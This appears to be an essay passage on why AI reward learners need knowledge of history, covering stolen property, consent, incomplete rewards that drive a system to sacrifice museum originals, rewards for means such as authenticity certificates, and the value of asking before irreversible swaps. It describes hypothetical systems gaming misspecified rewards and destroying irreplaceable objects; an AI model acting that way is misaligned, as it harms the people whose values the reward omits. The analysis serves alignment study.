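A learner that knows only about the latest transfer can still misjudge who is entitled to an object. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to political thinkers, gives the example of Smith, who steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones. The gift may be voluntary and honest, but Jones isn't entitled to the car, because Smith had no right to give it away. To judge Jones's claim, a learner has to trace the car's ownership back at least to the theft.

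People can accept this without accepting Nozick's opposition to most redistribution. Someone who supports high taxes can still believe that a thief should return a stolen car. A utilitarian may reply that theft matters only because it causes insecurity and encourages more theft. In that case the past is evidence about future harm, as the old bridge's record was evidence of its strength. A learner would still need to know the history, because the two sets of holdings look the same.

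Consent also depends on history. Suppose two people have each lost a kidney that saved a stranger's life. One volunteered, while the other was drugged by a surgeon who took the kidney. The medical results are the same, but only the second person is the victim of a serious crime. The surgeon can't fix this by persuading the victim to approve afterwards, because consent has to come before the operation. A learner that scored only how people feel at the end might favour operating first and persuading later.

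If two students hand in the same essay, a plagiarism checker can detect the match, but it can't determine from the words who copied whom. It's possible that neither did, as in Borges's story about Menard. The teacher needs drafts, dates or testimony to decide who deserves credit.

### When an incomplete score leads to large losses

A reward that leaves out something people value may still work well if no system optimises it very hard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a system does optimise it hard. In their model, resources are limited and a person's utility depends on several attributes of the world, but the system's reward includes only some of them. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's utility arbitrarily low.

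A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a museum divides a budget of 10 between new displays, d, and the care of originals, c, and that the true value of the result is ln d + ln c. The best division is 5 and 5, for a total of 3.22. A system that receives reward only for displays will move money away from the originals:

| Displays | Originals | Score the system sees | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
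| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

As the originals' share approaches zero, the system's score barely rises, while the true value falls without limit. How far it falls depends on the shape of the utility function. If the true value were √d + √c, spending everything on displays would reduce it only from 4.47 to 3.16.

The result applies to history when preserving objects with a valued past uses resources that the system could spend on something it is rewarded for. Old paintings need storage and repair, old buildings occupy expensive land, and ancient forests stand on minerals. The system cannot change what happened to painting A, but it can reduce the number of objects with such a past.

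The result doesn't apply when keeping the original doesn't lower the system's score. The system then has no incentive to destroy A, though it also has no reason to save A instead of B from a fire. Until someone can make a good copy, even a system that scores only A's appearance has to keep A.

The loss from replacing originals with copies is also probably limited. If a museum has 50 originals and each is worth 8 more than its copy, replacing them all loses 400, which is large but finite. A system that ignored consent or property in general could cause far larger losses.

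Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes can lead to better outcomes. One is to let the reward refer to the full state of the world, which helps with history only if the state includes a record of the past. The other is to let the person update the reward over time. This works well for displays, because the museum can always build new ones, but badly for originals, because an update can protect only those that still exist.

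A reward can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that giving even a slight reward to something useful only as a means can cause severe misalignment. Suppose finding a genuine Vermeer is worth 100 but takes 1,000 days on average, and the system mistakenly receives 5 for every day it holds a certificate of authenticity. Searching earns an average of only 0.1 per day, so the system holds a certificate and never looks for a painting. A learner that values certificates for their own sake could therefore do almost as badly as one that ignores history.

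Economists have studied a similar problem with employees. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares designing AI rewards to writing a contract for an employee who neglects any work the employer can't measure.

### Rules of conduct

Much of this might not require scoring objects. A system that never steals or deceives won't secretly replace A with B, sell B as the original or take Brown's car. Bader prefers something like this to Cohen's extra value for a separate reason. He thinks existing things may have a status that people should respect, rather than extra value. Rules are also easier to follow in one respect, since a system has to remember only its own actions, not a painting's whole history.

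But applying such rules often requires knowledge of the past. To avoid stealing a car, a system has to know who owns it, which depends on how people acquired it. If the system buys a car from Smith, it has stolen nothing and deceived nobody, but the car may be stolen. How well the system can follow a rule against buying stolen property depends on what it knows about where the car came from. Land registers and vehicle titles help because they are present records of part of the past, though forgers can fake these too.

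Rules against theft and deception also don't cover an owner's choices. A museum may legally throw away a painting it owns, and a company with a valid permit may mine an ancient dune. If they ask a system for advice, it needs some idea of what they would lose. A rule against destroying originals also doesn't determine which painting to rescue from a fire. Cohen thought his view sometimes requires people to preserve valuable things, not just avoid destroying them.

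### Waiting before an irreversible swap

A system that doesn't know whether people care about an original can take this uncertainty into account. Suppose a museum could replace A with a copy that is cheaper to maintain, for a gain of 1. There is a 20% chance that people care about having the original, and if they do, losing it costs them 8. The expected loss is

0.2 × 8 = 1.6

This is more than the gain of 1, so the system should keep A, even though it estimates that people probably don't care. It should swap only if the chance that they care is below 1 in 8.

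Asking first would be better still. There is an 80% chance of learning that nobody cares, in which case the museum can make the swap and gain 1. Otherwise it keeps A and loses nothing. The expected gain is 0.8, so asking is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than that. Even if the chance that people care were only 10%, asking would have an expected gain of 0.9, compared with 0.2 for replacing A immediately. If one answer settled the matter for 1,000 similar paintings, asking once could be worth 800 at the original 20% chance that people care.

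The system needs to be cautious mostly because nobody can undo the swap. If the museum put A in storage instead of destroying it, and correcting a mistake meant a loss of only 0.5, the expected loss would be 0.1, and the system could hang the copy and wait for complaints.

This reasoning helps only if the learner assigns some probability to history mattering. A model that assumes value depends only on present features assigns it zero probability, so it calculates an expected loss of zero however much people care. Developers could instead forbid the system from destroying anything, but then it would keep every old envelope and broken chair. If there is only a 1% chance that anyone would miss a chair, the expected loss at the same stakes is 0.08, and the museum should throw it away. To treat the chair and the painting differently when it can't ask about every object, the system needs at least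 a rough estimate of which histories people care about and which objects have them.
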